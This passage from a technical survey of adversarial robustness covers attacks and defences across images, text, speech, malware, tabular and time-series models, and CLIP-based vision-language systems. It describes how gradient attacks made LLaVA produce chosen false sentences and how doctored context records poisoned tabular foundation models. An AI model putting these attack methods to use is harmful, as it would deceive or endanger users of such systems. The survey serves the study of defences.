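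Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose all errors are equally harmful, and an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier correctly labels 96% of clean images and no attacked images. The average robust model in Bunzel's collection, with 87.5% clean and 53.4% robust accuracy, makes fewer errors than the ordinary classifier only if attackers alter more than about 14% of the images. For Bartoldson's model, the threshold is about 3%. Errors that an attacker chooses are often more harmful than accidental ones, which lowers both thresholds.

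### Robustness to changes outside the training set

All these figures assume that the attacker stays within the perturbation budget. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results for small CIFAR-10 networks trained with PGD. Robust accuracy fell from 47.0% at a perturbation size of 8/255 to 33.3% at 12/255, 22.3% at 16/255 and 11.5% at 32/255.

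Changing the norm can matter as much as increasing the budget. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so an ℓ1 budget of 75 lets an attacker switch 75 colour values from their minimum to their maximum. ImageNet models trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 have never seen any value change by more than four brightness levels. Wang and colleagues list AutoAttack results for several such models:

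| Model, trained only against ℓ∞ attacks | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L variant, images 224 pixels across | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
| The same model, images 320 pixels across | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| AdvXL's largest model | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

AdvXL shows that robustness from large-scale training can carry over to other norms, but its accuracy still falls by 24 points under ℓ1 attacks. The two ConvNeXt rows show that resolution also affects the results. The larger images have about twice as many pixels, so the same ℓ1 budget covers a smaller share of the picture. AdvXL's last training stage used images 336 pixels across, so some of its advantage over the models tested at 224 pixels may also come from resolution.

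Patches go far beyond these budgets. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers only 5% of a 224-by-224 image, but the attacker can freely set all 7,500 of its colour values, so the total change can be up to 100 times the ℓ1 budget of 75. Good results in the table are therefore weak evidence of robustness to stickers on road signs. Changes that are hard to see can also defeat a robust model if they take a different form, as Kassis and colleagues' smooth changes did.

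Natural corruptions, such as blur and noise, differ from all of these because nobody chooses them to cause an error. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 ordinary pretrained models on such corruptions, random colour changes, translucent geometric masks, altered objects and artistic versions of objects. Despite the title, all the tests were black-box, and none used a model's gradients to search for the worst change, so the results don't measure robustness to white-box attacks. The attack success rate ranged from 10.3% for the largest version of DINOv2, a model that learned from unlabelled images, to nearly 50% for ResNet50, an older and much smaller classifier.

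Models trained on ten times as much data had success rates 3.2 points lower on average. But larger models tend to be trained on more data, and when Zimmerli and colleagues separated the effects of data and size, ten times the data accounted for only 0.46 points and ten times the parameters for 12.5. The 36 models also differ in design, training method and data quality, so even the effect of size is a correlation. DINOv2 slightly outperformed models trained on about 155 times as many images, and Zimmerli and colleagues attribute this to its carefully selected data.

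They also fine-tuned three copies of ResNet50 on images, half of them masked. This is closer to ordinary data augmentation than to adversarial training, because the masks weren't chosen by searching for ones that fool the model. The copies learned to cope with masks of new shapes, sizes and orientations, but not new colours. Six people who labelled masked images stayed above 93% accuracy even with the most opaque masks, while the best models reached about 87% on such images.

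## What changes when the input is text, sound, a table or a time series?

Suitable changes for adversarial training are harder to find when the input is not an image. Words can't change by a small amount, the fields of a loan application depend on one another, and an altered program still has to work. Adversarial training has still helped with most of these inputs, but mainly against attacks similar to those used in training. For pretrained table models, altering the example records they read has worked better than retraining their weights.

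### Text classifiers

An attacker can try to fool a text classifier by swapping words or characters. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presented TextFooler, which deletes each word in turn to find which affect the classifier's score most. It then replaces the most important words with near-synonyms until the label changes. The attack needs only the classifier's scores, not its gradients. On film reviews, it reduced the accuracy of BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing about 6% of the words.

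Many of those swaps also changed the meaning. TextFooler chooses replacements whose embeddings are close to the original word's, but words that appear in similar sentences, such as "Tuesday" and "Wednesday", can have close embeddings and different meanings. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues asked people to judge altered texts. They found that 38% of the changes introduced grammatical errors, and when they tightened the attack's limits to match people's judgements, its success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. In *BERT is Robust!* (2021), Hauser and colleagues estimated that 96–99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve the meaning. A large part of BERT's apparent weakness therefore came from a badly chosen perturbation set, which allowed changes in meaning.

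Typing errors are a safer choice of perturbation because people can usually still understand the text. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, reduced BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 90.3% to 45.8% by changing one well-chosen character per review. Correcting the spelling with a separate model before classification restored accuracy to 75%, a better result than adversarial training gave.

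Training can help a lot when the developer fixes the list of permitted substitutions in advance. A long review has far too many combinations of substitutions to try them all, so in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia and colleagues trained a classifier on an upper bound on the loss over every combination. The resulting guarantee covers only substitutions on the list. Their classifier got 75% of film reviews right under attack, compared with 8% for ordinary training and 35% for training on randomly substituted words.

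Other developers avoid the search over words by altering the embeddings, which can change by any amount. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2017), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, added

δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂

to the embeddings of a text, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to those embeddings. This is the ℓ2 version of a one-step attack. It reduced the error rate on unaltered film reviews from 7.4% to 6.2%, while random changes of the same size reduced it only to 7.2%. FreeLB (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) takes several steps and uses the weight gradients from all of them in one update. It raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a set of language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4.

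Adversarial training improved clean accuracy here, whereas it usually lowers clean accuracy in image classifiers. One likely reason is that the changes to an embedding are small and rarely turn one word into another, so a text classifier can keep using every informative word, while an image classifier stops using weak features that the attacker can reverse. Another likely reason is that developers often fine-tune language models on little data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improves clean accuracy on images too when training images are scarce.

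Higher clean accuracy doesn't show that a model is robust to real word substitutions, which can move an embedding much further than the perturbations used in training. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) found in *Searching for an Effective Defender* that FreeLB protected classifiers considerably better when its search took more steps and could go further from the original embeddings.

### Speech

A sound recording is closer to an image, because it consists of thousands of numbers per second that can each change slightly, and the right answer is whatever a listener hears. In *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), Carlini and Wagner used gradients to make Mozilla's DeepSpeech transcribe recordings as any phrase they chose, with a 100% success rate and barely audible changes. The altered recordings failed when played through a loudspeaker, but later attacks partly overcame this by optimising over simulated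 rooms, much as attacks on physical objects optimise over simulated conditions.

Large-scale pretraining has not solved the problem. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, learned from 680,000 hours of audio and copes well with accents and background noise. *There Is More Than One Kind of Robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) made it produce badly wrong transcripts, and sometimes a sentence the attacker had chosen, by adding noise 35–45 decibels quieter than the speech, or about 1/56 to 1/178 of its amplitude. *Muting Whisper* (Raina, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a universal attack in which the same 0.64-second sound, added to the start of each recording, made Whisper return an empty transcript for more than 97% of them.

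The more convincing defences for speech have used added noise instead of adversarial training. Olivier and Raj adapted randomised smoothing to speech recognition in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021). Their system adds noise to several copies of a recording, cleans each copy with speech-enhancement software and combines the transcripts by voting. It withstood adaptive attacks that used inaudible noise, and only very audible distortion broke it. They tested it on recognisers older than Whisper. Adversarial training for speech takes a lot of computation, because every attack step has to run a long recording through a large model.

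### Software files

A malware author can change almost any byte of a file, but the program must still run and do its harm. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) sets out the requirements for such an attack. The changes must be available to the attacker, keep the program's behaviour, look plausible and survive any clean-up before the detector runs. Gradients can show which features would make a file look harmless, but the attacker still has to find a real program with those features, and adding code to change one feature usually changes others. Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted pieces of harmless Android apps into malicious ones and evaded both a standard detector and a hardened version. The attack took a few minutes per app on average.

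A malicious program is still malicious after its file is modified, as long as it behaves the same way. This makes malware a better fit for adversarial training than text, provided the developer can generate working variants quickly enough. Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) sped up this step in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*. Training on a faster version of an attack usually protected the detector against the full version, and in the best case the attack's success rate fell from 90% to 5%. Adding randomly transformed files to the training data did not stop the strongest attacks.

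Training on altered feature vectors without checking that any real file matches them would take even less computation. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) tested such shortcuts for text, botnet traffic and malware in *On the Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. In some cases the shortcuts worked as well as training on realistic examples, and in others they helped little, so a developer has to test them against real attacks.

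### What a loan applicant can change

Tables combine these difficulties. Suppose someone applies for a loan at 12% annual interest, and the lender's model reads this record:

| Field | Value | What the applicant can do |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | $12,000 | Ask for less or more |
| Term | 36 months | Switch to 60 months, but nothing in between |
| Annual income | $48,000 | Overstate it, as far as the lender's checks allow |
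| Open credit accounts | 6, out of 14 ever opened | Close some before applying |
| Past bankruptcies | 1 | Nothing |
| Monthly payment | $398.57 | Nothing directly |

The loan amount, term and interest rate determine the monthly payment. If the applicant lowers the requested amount to $10,000, the monthly payment must fall to $332.14 and the loan-to-income ratio must fall from 0.25 to 0.21. Ordinary PGD would change each field separately and produce a record that no lender's software could generate.

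A single budget also allows changes of very different sizes in different fields. Suppose the program rescales every field to between 0 and 1, incomes in the data range from $0 to $1 million, and open accounts range from 0 to 40. A change of 0.05 then lets the applicant close two accounts, which is easy, or claim an extra $50,000, which would more than double the stated income. A realistic threat model needs a separate limit for each field, based on how difficult or expensive a change would be for the applicant and how likely the lender is to notice it.

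The right prediction for a changed loan application depends on how the change came about. An applicant who lies about income is as likely to default as before, so the altered record is an adversarial example. An applicant who actually borrows less may be a better risk, and the lender should probably reconsider. A model trained to ignore both kinds of change would be more robust but worse at predicting default.

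### Pretrained models for tables

TabPFN and TabICL are pretrained on large numbers of synthetic tables, so a bank, for example, can use one without training it. The bank supplies a new record along with up to several thousand past records and their outcomes, called the context, and the model predicts the new record's outcome in a single pass. The context provides much of the information about the task that an ordinary classifier stores in its weights.

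*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks on TabPFNv2 and TabICL, using data on loan applications, phishing addresses and intensive-care patients. The gradient attack is a version of PGD that penalises records that break the data's rules, such as a payment that doesn't match the loan, and repairs the record after every step. The strongest attack, CAA, follows this with an evolutionary search, which needs no gradients. The attacker has full access to the weights and the context, and a perturbation budget of 0.5.

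On the loan data, CAA cut TabPFNv2's recall, the share of positive cases it labels positive, from 59.7% to 9.0%. XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, did about as badly, falling from 67.9% to 10.3%. The most robust specialised model, a neural network called STG, kept a recall of 52.6% under attack. Recall doesn't count false alarms, so a model that labelled everything positive would score 100%.

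Djilani and colleagues tried two defences, both with a budget of 0.3. One was adversarial fine-tuning, which updates the weights as in image models. The other, adversarial in-context learning, leaves the weights alone and changes the context:

1. Split the context into five parts.
2. Attack the records in one part while the model uses the other four as its context.
3. Replace the attacked records with their altered versions, but keep the correct labels.
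4. Repeat for the other parts, for up to 20 rounds. Always start from the original records, so that no alteration exceeds the budget.

The bank then gives the model this altered context for every prediction. The table shows recall when the defences used CAA to generate their examples.

| Data | Model | Clean, no defence | CAA, no defence | CAA, fine-tuned weights | CAA, altered context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
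| Loans | TabPFNv2 | 59.7% | 9.0% | 12.0% | 41.2% |
| Loans | TabICL | 59.6% | 10.2% | 20.4% | 39.6% |
| Phishing | TabPFNv2 | 97.1% | 25.2% | 31.2% | 69.4% |
| Phishing | TabICL | 96.7% | 20.2% | 22.6% | 75.6% |
| Intensive care | TabPFNv2 | 70.7% | 30.8% | 31.1% | 51.5% |
| Intensive care | TabICL | 75.5% | 30.5% | 32.2% | 54.7% |

Altering the context worked much better in all six cases, and it lowered overall accuracy on clean records by only 0.1 to 2.1 points. Djilani and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning did so little because these models rely more on their context than on their weights for a new task. That is plausible, but the initial learning rate for fine-tuning was also very low, at one millionth, so the weights may hardly have moved.

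The defence's effectiveness depended heavily on the attack used in training. When the defence used only the gradient attack to alter the context, TabPFNv2 kept 94.7% recall on phishing addresses under that same attack but 25.9% under CAA, hardly better than with no defence. Image classifiers trained with FGSM fail in the same way.

Specialised models still did better after adversarial training. The best of them kept 69.9% on loans, 91.8% on phishing and 66.6% on intensive care. However, recall alone can make a useless model look good. TabNet, which led on phishing, recognised 0% of positive loan records after the same kind of training, even without an attack. Altering the context never caused such a collapse.

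I would expect stronger attacks to lower the defended scores, because there are signs that the gradients of these models mislead attackers.

Attacks computed on a simpler model can fool a tabular foundation model more often than direct attacks do. For a bachelor's thesis, *Investigating Local Robustness of TabPFN on Small Numerical Binary Classification Tasks*, Scholten (2026) ran a small test of PGD on 142 breast-cancer records with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25. The attack succeeded on 12 records when aimed directly at TabPFN. It succeeded on 49 when aimed at a simple linear classifier, and about 45 of those altered records also fooled TabPFN. The pattern was equally clear on spam data but weaker on radar data. Djilani and colleagues saw something similar on phishing addresses, where alterations computed on a small neural network reduced TabICL's recall to 17.5%, compared with 20.3% for a direct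 attack.

Longer searches also make the attack stronger. On phishing addresses, running the evolutionary search for 200 rounds instead of 50 cut the undefended models' recall by more than half. The main tests used 100 rounds. A fair test of the altered context would add longer searches and transferred attacks.

Keeping the context secret gives some protection. An attacker who had TabPFNv2 and the lender's full context reduced recall on loans to 9.2%, but one who had only a tenth of the context reduced it to 46.0%. An attacker who instead had ten thousand different records from the same source reduced it to 32.6%.

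The context also gives attackers a new target. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, planted 10 doctored records in a context of 2,000 records of network traffic. Each had extreme values in certain fields and was labelled "harmless". When malicious traffic carried the same extreme values, TabPFN-2.5 classified 95.9% of it as harmless and TabICL classified 99.7% as harmless. An attacker who could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled records entered the context did no consistent damage. Nassiri and colleagues also altered the records to be classified, which was usually more effective than adding random noise of the same size. However, they let every field change, so some of the altered records may not correspond to any possible traffic.

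Results are more reassuring for attacks that don't search for each record's weak point. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 datasets, using distorted fields and corrupted contexts. TabPFN had the higher average score in all nine conditions, although the difference in one was within the margin of error.

Some papers use "adversarial training" to mean selecting difficult training data rather than defending against altered records. In *Robust Tabular Foundation Models*, Peroni, Le and Sheinin (2025) let the adversary choose which synthetic tables TabPFN trains on, favouring those on which the model performs poorly. This improved a standard measure of accuracy by up to 6%. *RAD-TFM* extends the method to particular fields of application.

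### Time-series forecasting

Forecasting models predict future values, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, from past ones. An attacker might falsify the readings before they reach the model. The right answer is then unusually clear, because false meter readings don't change how much electricity people will use, though they might if the operator acts on the forecast. The readings are numbers, so gradients are often available.

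*Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks on six pretrained forecasters using eight datasets. The attacker may change only a limited share of the past readings, each by a limited amount. If the limit is a quarter of 128 readings, the attacker changes the last 32, because recent readings usually affect the forecast most. The table shows the rise in average error divided by the error without an attack, so 1 means the error doubled. SimBA is a black-box attack that tries random changes and keeps those that increase the error.

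| Model | PGD, range over the datasets | SimBA, range over the datasets |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.59 to 48.79 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| TabPFN-TS | not applicable | 0.52 to 2.50 |
| Chronos | not applicable | 0.05 to 1.11 |

Chronos and TabPFN-TS convert readings into discrete categories, which blocks ordinary gradient attacks. TimeMoE allows them, but SimBA, which doesn't use gradients, did more damage than PGD on every dataset. PGD's small effect on TimeMoE therefore probably reflects misleading gradients rather than robustness. UniTS was the most robust overall and nearly as accurate as TimesFM on clean data, so the most accurate forecasters are not necessarily the most fragile.

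The budget is hard to interpret because it depends on the unit of measurement. Zhang and colleagues let each reading move by ε times the variance of the series. Suppose a factory's readings have a standard deviation of 10 kilowatts. The variance is 100, so ε = 0.25 allows changes of 25 kilowatts. If the same readings are in megawatts, the variance is 0.0001, and the permitted change is 25 watts. Unless the software rescales the readings first, damage can't be compared across datasets, though it can still be compared between models tested on the same dataset.

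An operator would probably notice the worst failures. On electricity data, TimesFM's error normally averages 27% of consumption, so a 27-fold rise would make its forecasts wrong by more than seven times actual consumption. Attacks that steer the forecast are harder to spot. Zhang and colleagues used PGD to push TimesFM towards rescaled, flipped or steadily drifting forecasts, and closed 58–80% of the gap to those targets on average. Attempts to change only part of a forecast mostly failed on the other models.

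Attackers without access to the model may do much less harm. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports transferred attacks on four conventional forecasters, using data from electricity transformers. PGD raised the average squared error by 4.6%, and the strongest of the five standard attacks raised it by 6.4%. In live use, an attacker may also see only a short stretch of history. *INTARG* (2026) describes an attack for this setting that changes the input only when the model is confident, which makes the changes more damaging and harder to detect.

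Researchers have tried adversarial training on conventional forecasters, and *INTARG* notes that defences in this area often reduce accuracy or take more computing time. Zhang and colleagues tested no defences on the pretrained models and left adversarial training to future work. Other groups have developed defences that don't use it. Bhardwaj, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *MorphStrata*, keep several randomised copies of a forecaster so that an attacker can't prepare for one fixed model. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) proposes a detector for energy forecasters built on language models, and warns that many earlier detectors learned from known attacks and can miss new ones.

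## Do systems built on a robust pretrained model inherit its robustness?

Systems built on a robust pretrained model inherit part of its robustness. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, gets about 75% of questions right on a standard test, but only 3% when an attacker may change every colour value by up to two brightness levels. Replacing only LLaVA's image encoder with an adversarially fine-tuned one raises its accuracy under this attack to between 34% and 52%, depending on the fine-tuning method. There is also a theory of how adversarial pretraining could protect a model on tasks it has never seen, but so far it covers only very simple networks.

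### One encoder in many systems

CLIP consists of an image encoder F and a text encoder T, which OpenAI trained together so that an image and its caption get similar embeddings. To use it as a classifier, a developer writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP chooses the class k with the highest

cos(F(x), T(t_k)),

where t_k is the caption and the cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. This needs no training on the new classes, so researchers call it zero-shot classification.

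Vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in words, often use the same image encoder. In LLaVA, for example, a small connecting layer passes CLIP's image embeddings to a language model. Developers commonly freeze the encoder, so many of these models contain identical public weights.

Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *AdPO*, measured how much damage an attack can do through this encoder. With a budget of 2/255, LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, fell from 74.5% to 2.9%, and its accuracy on questions about text in images fell from 37.1% to 0.5%. With 4/255, VQAv2 accuracy fell to zero. An attacker could also choose what LLaVA wrote. Liu and colleagues chose five sentences, including a false medical finding and a false report of an earthquake, and tested each on 20 images at 4/255. LLaVA produced the chosen sentence in all 100 attempts.

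### Two ways to fine-tune the encoder

Adversarial training of such a system from scratch would take a huge amount of compute, so researchers take the pretrained encoder and train it briefly on attacked images. The two best-known methods, TeCoA and FARE, differ in the objective they use to train the embedding.

TeCoA needs labelled images. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, it uses ImageNet and turns each class name into a caption. It then solves

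min_θ E[max_δ CE(cos(F_θ(x + δ), T(t₁)), …, cos(F_θ(x + δ), T(t_K)); y)],

where CE is the cross-entropy loss and y is the correct class. This is Mądry and colleagues' objective with similarities to captions as the scores. Suppose the correct caption has a similarity of 0.27 and its nearest rival 0.24. CLIP multiplies similarities by about 100 before it turns them into probabilities, so in a contest between these two the correct caption gets about 95%. If an attack changes the similarities to 0.25 and 0.26, it gets only 27%. TeCoA trains the image encoder on such attacked images until the correct caption wins again.

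FARE needs neither labels nor captions. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, F₀, and solves

min_θ E[max_δ ‖F_θ(x + δ) − F₀(x)‖²].

The attack alters the image to move the new encoder's embedding as far as possible from the original encoder's embedding of the unaltered image, and training reduces that distance. The permitted changes include leaving the image as it is, so the worst-case distance is at least as large as the distance for the unaltered image. A low loss therefore means that the new encoder's embeddings are close to the original ones, both for unaltered images and under attack.

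Developers can put a FARE encoder into LLaVA without retraining anything else, because the language model learned to interpret the original embeddings and FARE's are nearly the same. TeCoA, by contrast, trains the encoder only to rank the correct class caption first. An embedding also carries a lot of information that doesn't help tell ImageNet's classes apart, such as how many people are in the picture or what a sign says, and TeCoA's loss does little to preserve it.

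*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann et al., 2024) introduced FARE and measured how far the embeddings of ImageNet pictures move from the original embeddings. The table gives average squared distances, with attacks at 4/255.

| Image encoder | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA, fine-tuned at 2/255 | 236.9 | 301.9 |
| TeCoA, fine-tuned at 4/255 | 292.7 | 335.0 |
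| FARE, fine-tuned at 2/255 | 32.7 | 103.9 |
| FARE, fine-tuned at 4/255 | 47.6 | 81.9 |

Both methods greatly limit the effect of an attack. But most of TeCoA's embedding shift occurs even on clean images, so a language model behind it receives unfamiliar embeddings without any attack. In the FARE rows, fine-tuning at the larger budget reduces the shift under attack but increases it on clean images.

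### What the larger model inherits

Liu and colleagues put several encoders into the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA and attacked the resulting models. All the fine-tuned encoders in the table were trained against attacks of only 2/255. COCO is a captioning test scored by how well the model's captions match human-written ones, and scores can exceed 100. AdvSimplex and AdPO came after FARE.

| Image encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 2/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 |
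|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 66.9% | 33.8% | 21.8% |
| FARE | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 34.9% | 23.0% |
| AdvSimplex | 111.5 | 55.8 | 32.6 | 71.0% | 38.4% | 26.1% |
| AdPO | 115.3 | 68.9 | 47.6 | 73.6% | 52.3% | 37.6% |

The language model in these tests was not trained on attacked images, so any robustness LLaVA has here comes from the encoder. With FARE, LLaVA keeps about half of its clean accuracy on VQAv2 under attacks at 2/255 and about a third at 4/255.

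FARE's advantage over TeCoA is mainly on clean images, as the embedding distances suggest. Their attacked scores on VQAv2 are only about a point apart, which means little in a test on 500 images. On questions about writing in pictures, clean accuracy was 37.1% with the original encoder, 31.9% with FARE and 24.1% with TeCoA. In one example, LLaVA was given an unaltered photograph of a tray with a sandwich and chips. It described a motorcycle parked in front of a wooden fence when it used TeCoA's encoder, and wrote "A table of food" when it used FARE's.

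The fine-tuned encoders also work on clean images with a larger language model. Schlarmann and colleagues put the same encoders into the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA without retraining, and FARE again did better than TeCoA on every benchmark. They did not attack the larger model because of the computation required.

Attackers succeed far less often when they want a particular sentence than when they want any wrong answer. When Liu and colleagues repeated the attack with the five chosen sentences, it succeeded in 6 of 100 attempts with TeCoA's encoder, 3 with FARE's and none with AdPO's. (Their summary gives 4% for TeCoA, but the counts for the five sentences add up to 6.) Each attempt ran for 10,000 steps, so this was a serious search. However, an attempt counted as a success only if the reply contained the target text, and an attacker might be satisfied with a reply that means much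 the same. Zero successes in 100 attempts is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

These tests come fairly close to adaptive attacks. The fine-tuned encoders contain no randomness, rounding or other component that would hide the gradient, and the attack targeted LLaVA's final answers, whereas FARE and AdPO train the encoder only against attacks on its embedding. However, the main test used a single attack, 100-step PGD with an automatic step size. Liu and colleagues also tried five other attacks, including two designed for vision-language models, and found that AdPO's encoder remained robust. A combination of attacks, as in AutoAttack, would be a stricter test.

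### Training through a language model

FARE preserves the whole embedding, whether or not each part affects the language model's output. AdPO instead uses that output to fine-tune the encoder.

The method borrows from direct preference optimisation, which developers normally use to make a language model favour replies that people prefer. AdPO needs no human judgements. For each training image x, the program makes an attacked version x′ by pushing its embedding away from the original, as in FARE, and asks the model to describe both pictures. The description of the clean image, y⁺, becomes the preferred reply, and the description of the attacked image, y⁻, becomes the rejected one. Training then minimises

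−log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x′)/π₀(y⁻|x′)]).

Here π is the probability the model gives a description, π₀ is the same probability before training, β is 0.1, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is 0.69. If training makes the misleading description a hundred times less likely and doesn't change the probability of the good one, the loss drops to 0.49.

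If training only makes one wrong description less likely, the model could switch to a different mistake. AdPO therefore adds a second term that raises the probability of the right description, y⁺, given the attacked image. This term gives more weight to words that already have a high probability under the model, because strongly raising the probability of unlikely words tends to damage the model's performance elsewhere.

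Fine-tuning changed only the image encoder's weights and took two passes through ImageNet, with ten attack steps for each image. Liu and colleagues also saved computation by training the encoder with a small language model of 450 million parameters and then moving it into the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA. Its improvement over earlier encoders carried over to LLaVA, whose language model had played no part in the training.

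AdPO's lead is surprisingly large. The other seven fine-tuned encoders scored between 33.8% and 38.4% on VQAv2 at 2/255, while AdPO scored 52.3% and lost less than one point of clean accuracy. Random variation from testing on 500 images can't explain a 14-point gap. Nobody outside the project seems to have repeated the test, and the history of defences on images is a reason to wait for a replication before trusting the result.

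DAFT, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues proposed in July 2026, combines ideas from TeCoA and FARE. One part of its loss is FARE's squared distance to the original embedding. The other part uses text, as in TeCoA, but with full captions instead of class names. For each attacked image, training pulls the embedding towards the image's own caption and away from whichever other caption in the batch matches the attacked image best. A caption such as "a crane is lifting a large piece of concrete" mentions things that ImageNet's labels leave out, so the method should preserve more of what a language model needs.

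Wang and colleagues report that DAFT's encoder is more robust than earlier ones in classification, captioning and question answering. In one example, an attack at 2/255 makes LLaVA describe a construction crane as a giraffe when it uses TeCoA's or FARE's encoder, but it still mentions a crane when it uses DAFT's. They argue that FARE is weakest against attacks on the match between image and text, which its loss doesn't represent. AdPO's results fit this explanation because AdPO also takes text into account, but it differs from FARE in several other ways.

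All these methods change the image encoder and leave the text side unchanged, so they would add no defence against an attacker who alters the question or caption instead of the picture.

### Hardening an encoder once for many tasks

In *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) tested whether hardening an encoder once with their method, ZePAD, can protect it on many tasks. Their attacker downloads a public encoder and computes one universal perturbation on it, without knowing what task the encoder will be used for. The attacker can then try that perturbation on every product that contains the encoder.

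ZePAD uses three encoders. The developer adversarially fine-tunes two public ones, which their makers pretrained in different ways, and trains a further encoder from scratch on clean local data only. Each encoder gets its own small classifier, or head. To combine the three predictions, the program looks at how confident each branch is. If m is the highest probability that a branch gives to any class, its weight is proportional to

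m · exp(3(m − 0.5)).

A branch that is 90% confident therefore gets about 3.7 times the weight of one that is 60% confident. Lei and colleagues expect the clean branch to be most confident on ordinary images and the fine-tuned branches to be most confident on attacked ones.

To test whether the protection lasts, they fine-tuned the encoders on CIFAR-10 and then trained new heads for other tasks. The table gives averages over eleven public encoders, with a budget of 10/255. "Single encoder" means the public encoder with a new head and no defence. The last column gives the results when the developer repeats the adversarial fine-tuning on each task's data.

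| New task | Clean, single encoder | Clean, ZePAD tuned once | Attacked, single encoder | Attacked, ZePAD tuned once | Attacked, ZePAD tuned for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 (ten everyday classes) | 82.6% | 84.9% | 52.0% | 73.2% | 73.1% |
| Animals | 88.5% | 92.1% | 54.2% | 73.9% | 88.5% |
| Traffic signs | 79.2% | 83.3% | 17.2% | 55.0% | 74.9% |
| 20 ImageNet classes | 63.1% | 65.3% | 33.2% | 51.3% | 62.5% |
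| House numbers | 66.4% | 77.1% | 13.1% | 59.5% | 87.0% |

A single round of fine-tuning helped on every task. It worked as well as task-specific tuning on STL10, whose classes are nearly the same as CIFAR-10's, but it was 20 points worse on traffic signs and 27 points worse on house numbers. Robustness carries over best, it seems, when the new task resembles the one used for hardening. (Some of the gap has nothing to do with attacks. On house numbers, tuning for the task also raised clean accuracy from 77.1% to 94.6%.)

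Lei and colleagues kept the fine-tuned encoders frozen while they trained the heads, so their results show that the protection can carry over to other tasks but don't show whether it survives further training of the encoder. Ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to preserve the protection, because its loss doesn't favour robust features over fragile ones.

The claim of "zero sacrifice" also needs some care. ZePAD has three encoders and the comparison model has one, so the gain in clean accuracy may come from combining them. In a test on the animal pictures, Lei and colleagues took out one component at a time:

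| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One public encoder | 85.0% | 35.5% |
| Three encoders, no adversarial fine-tuning | 90.8% | 59.4% |
| Two adversarially fine-tuned encoders, no clean branch | 84.5% | 72.5% |
| All of ZePAD | 91.7% | 74.7% |

Adding more encoders, without any adversarial training, accounts for more than half of the improvement under attack. The attacker had computed the perturbation on one public encoder, and it didn't transfer well to the others. Extra encoders are therefore useful against someone who attacks many products at once, but someone who targets a single product can compute the perturbation on all of its encoders.

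None of the main tests covers that second attacker. In the paper's "white-box" setting, the attacker has both of the public encoders that the developer started from, but does not optimise the perturbation against the finished system, with its fine-tuned weights, heads and clean branch. A white-box attacker would normally have all of these. On four of the six datasets, average accuracy was higher in this setting than in the one where the attacker knew less (80.7% compared with 74.9% on traffic signs, for instance). The two settings used different pairs of encoders, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the attack made little use of the extra knowledge. An adaptive attack would search for a single perturbation that fools all three branches together.

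### Adjusting the system while it is in use

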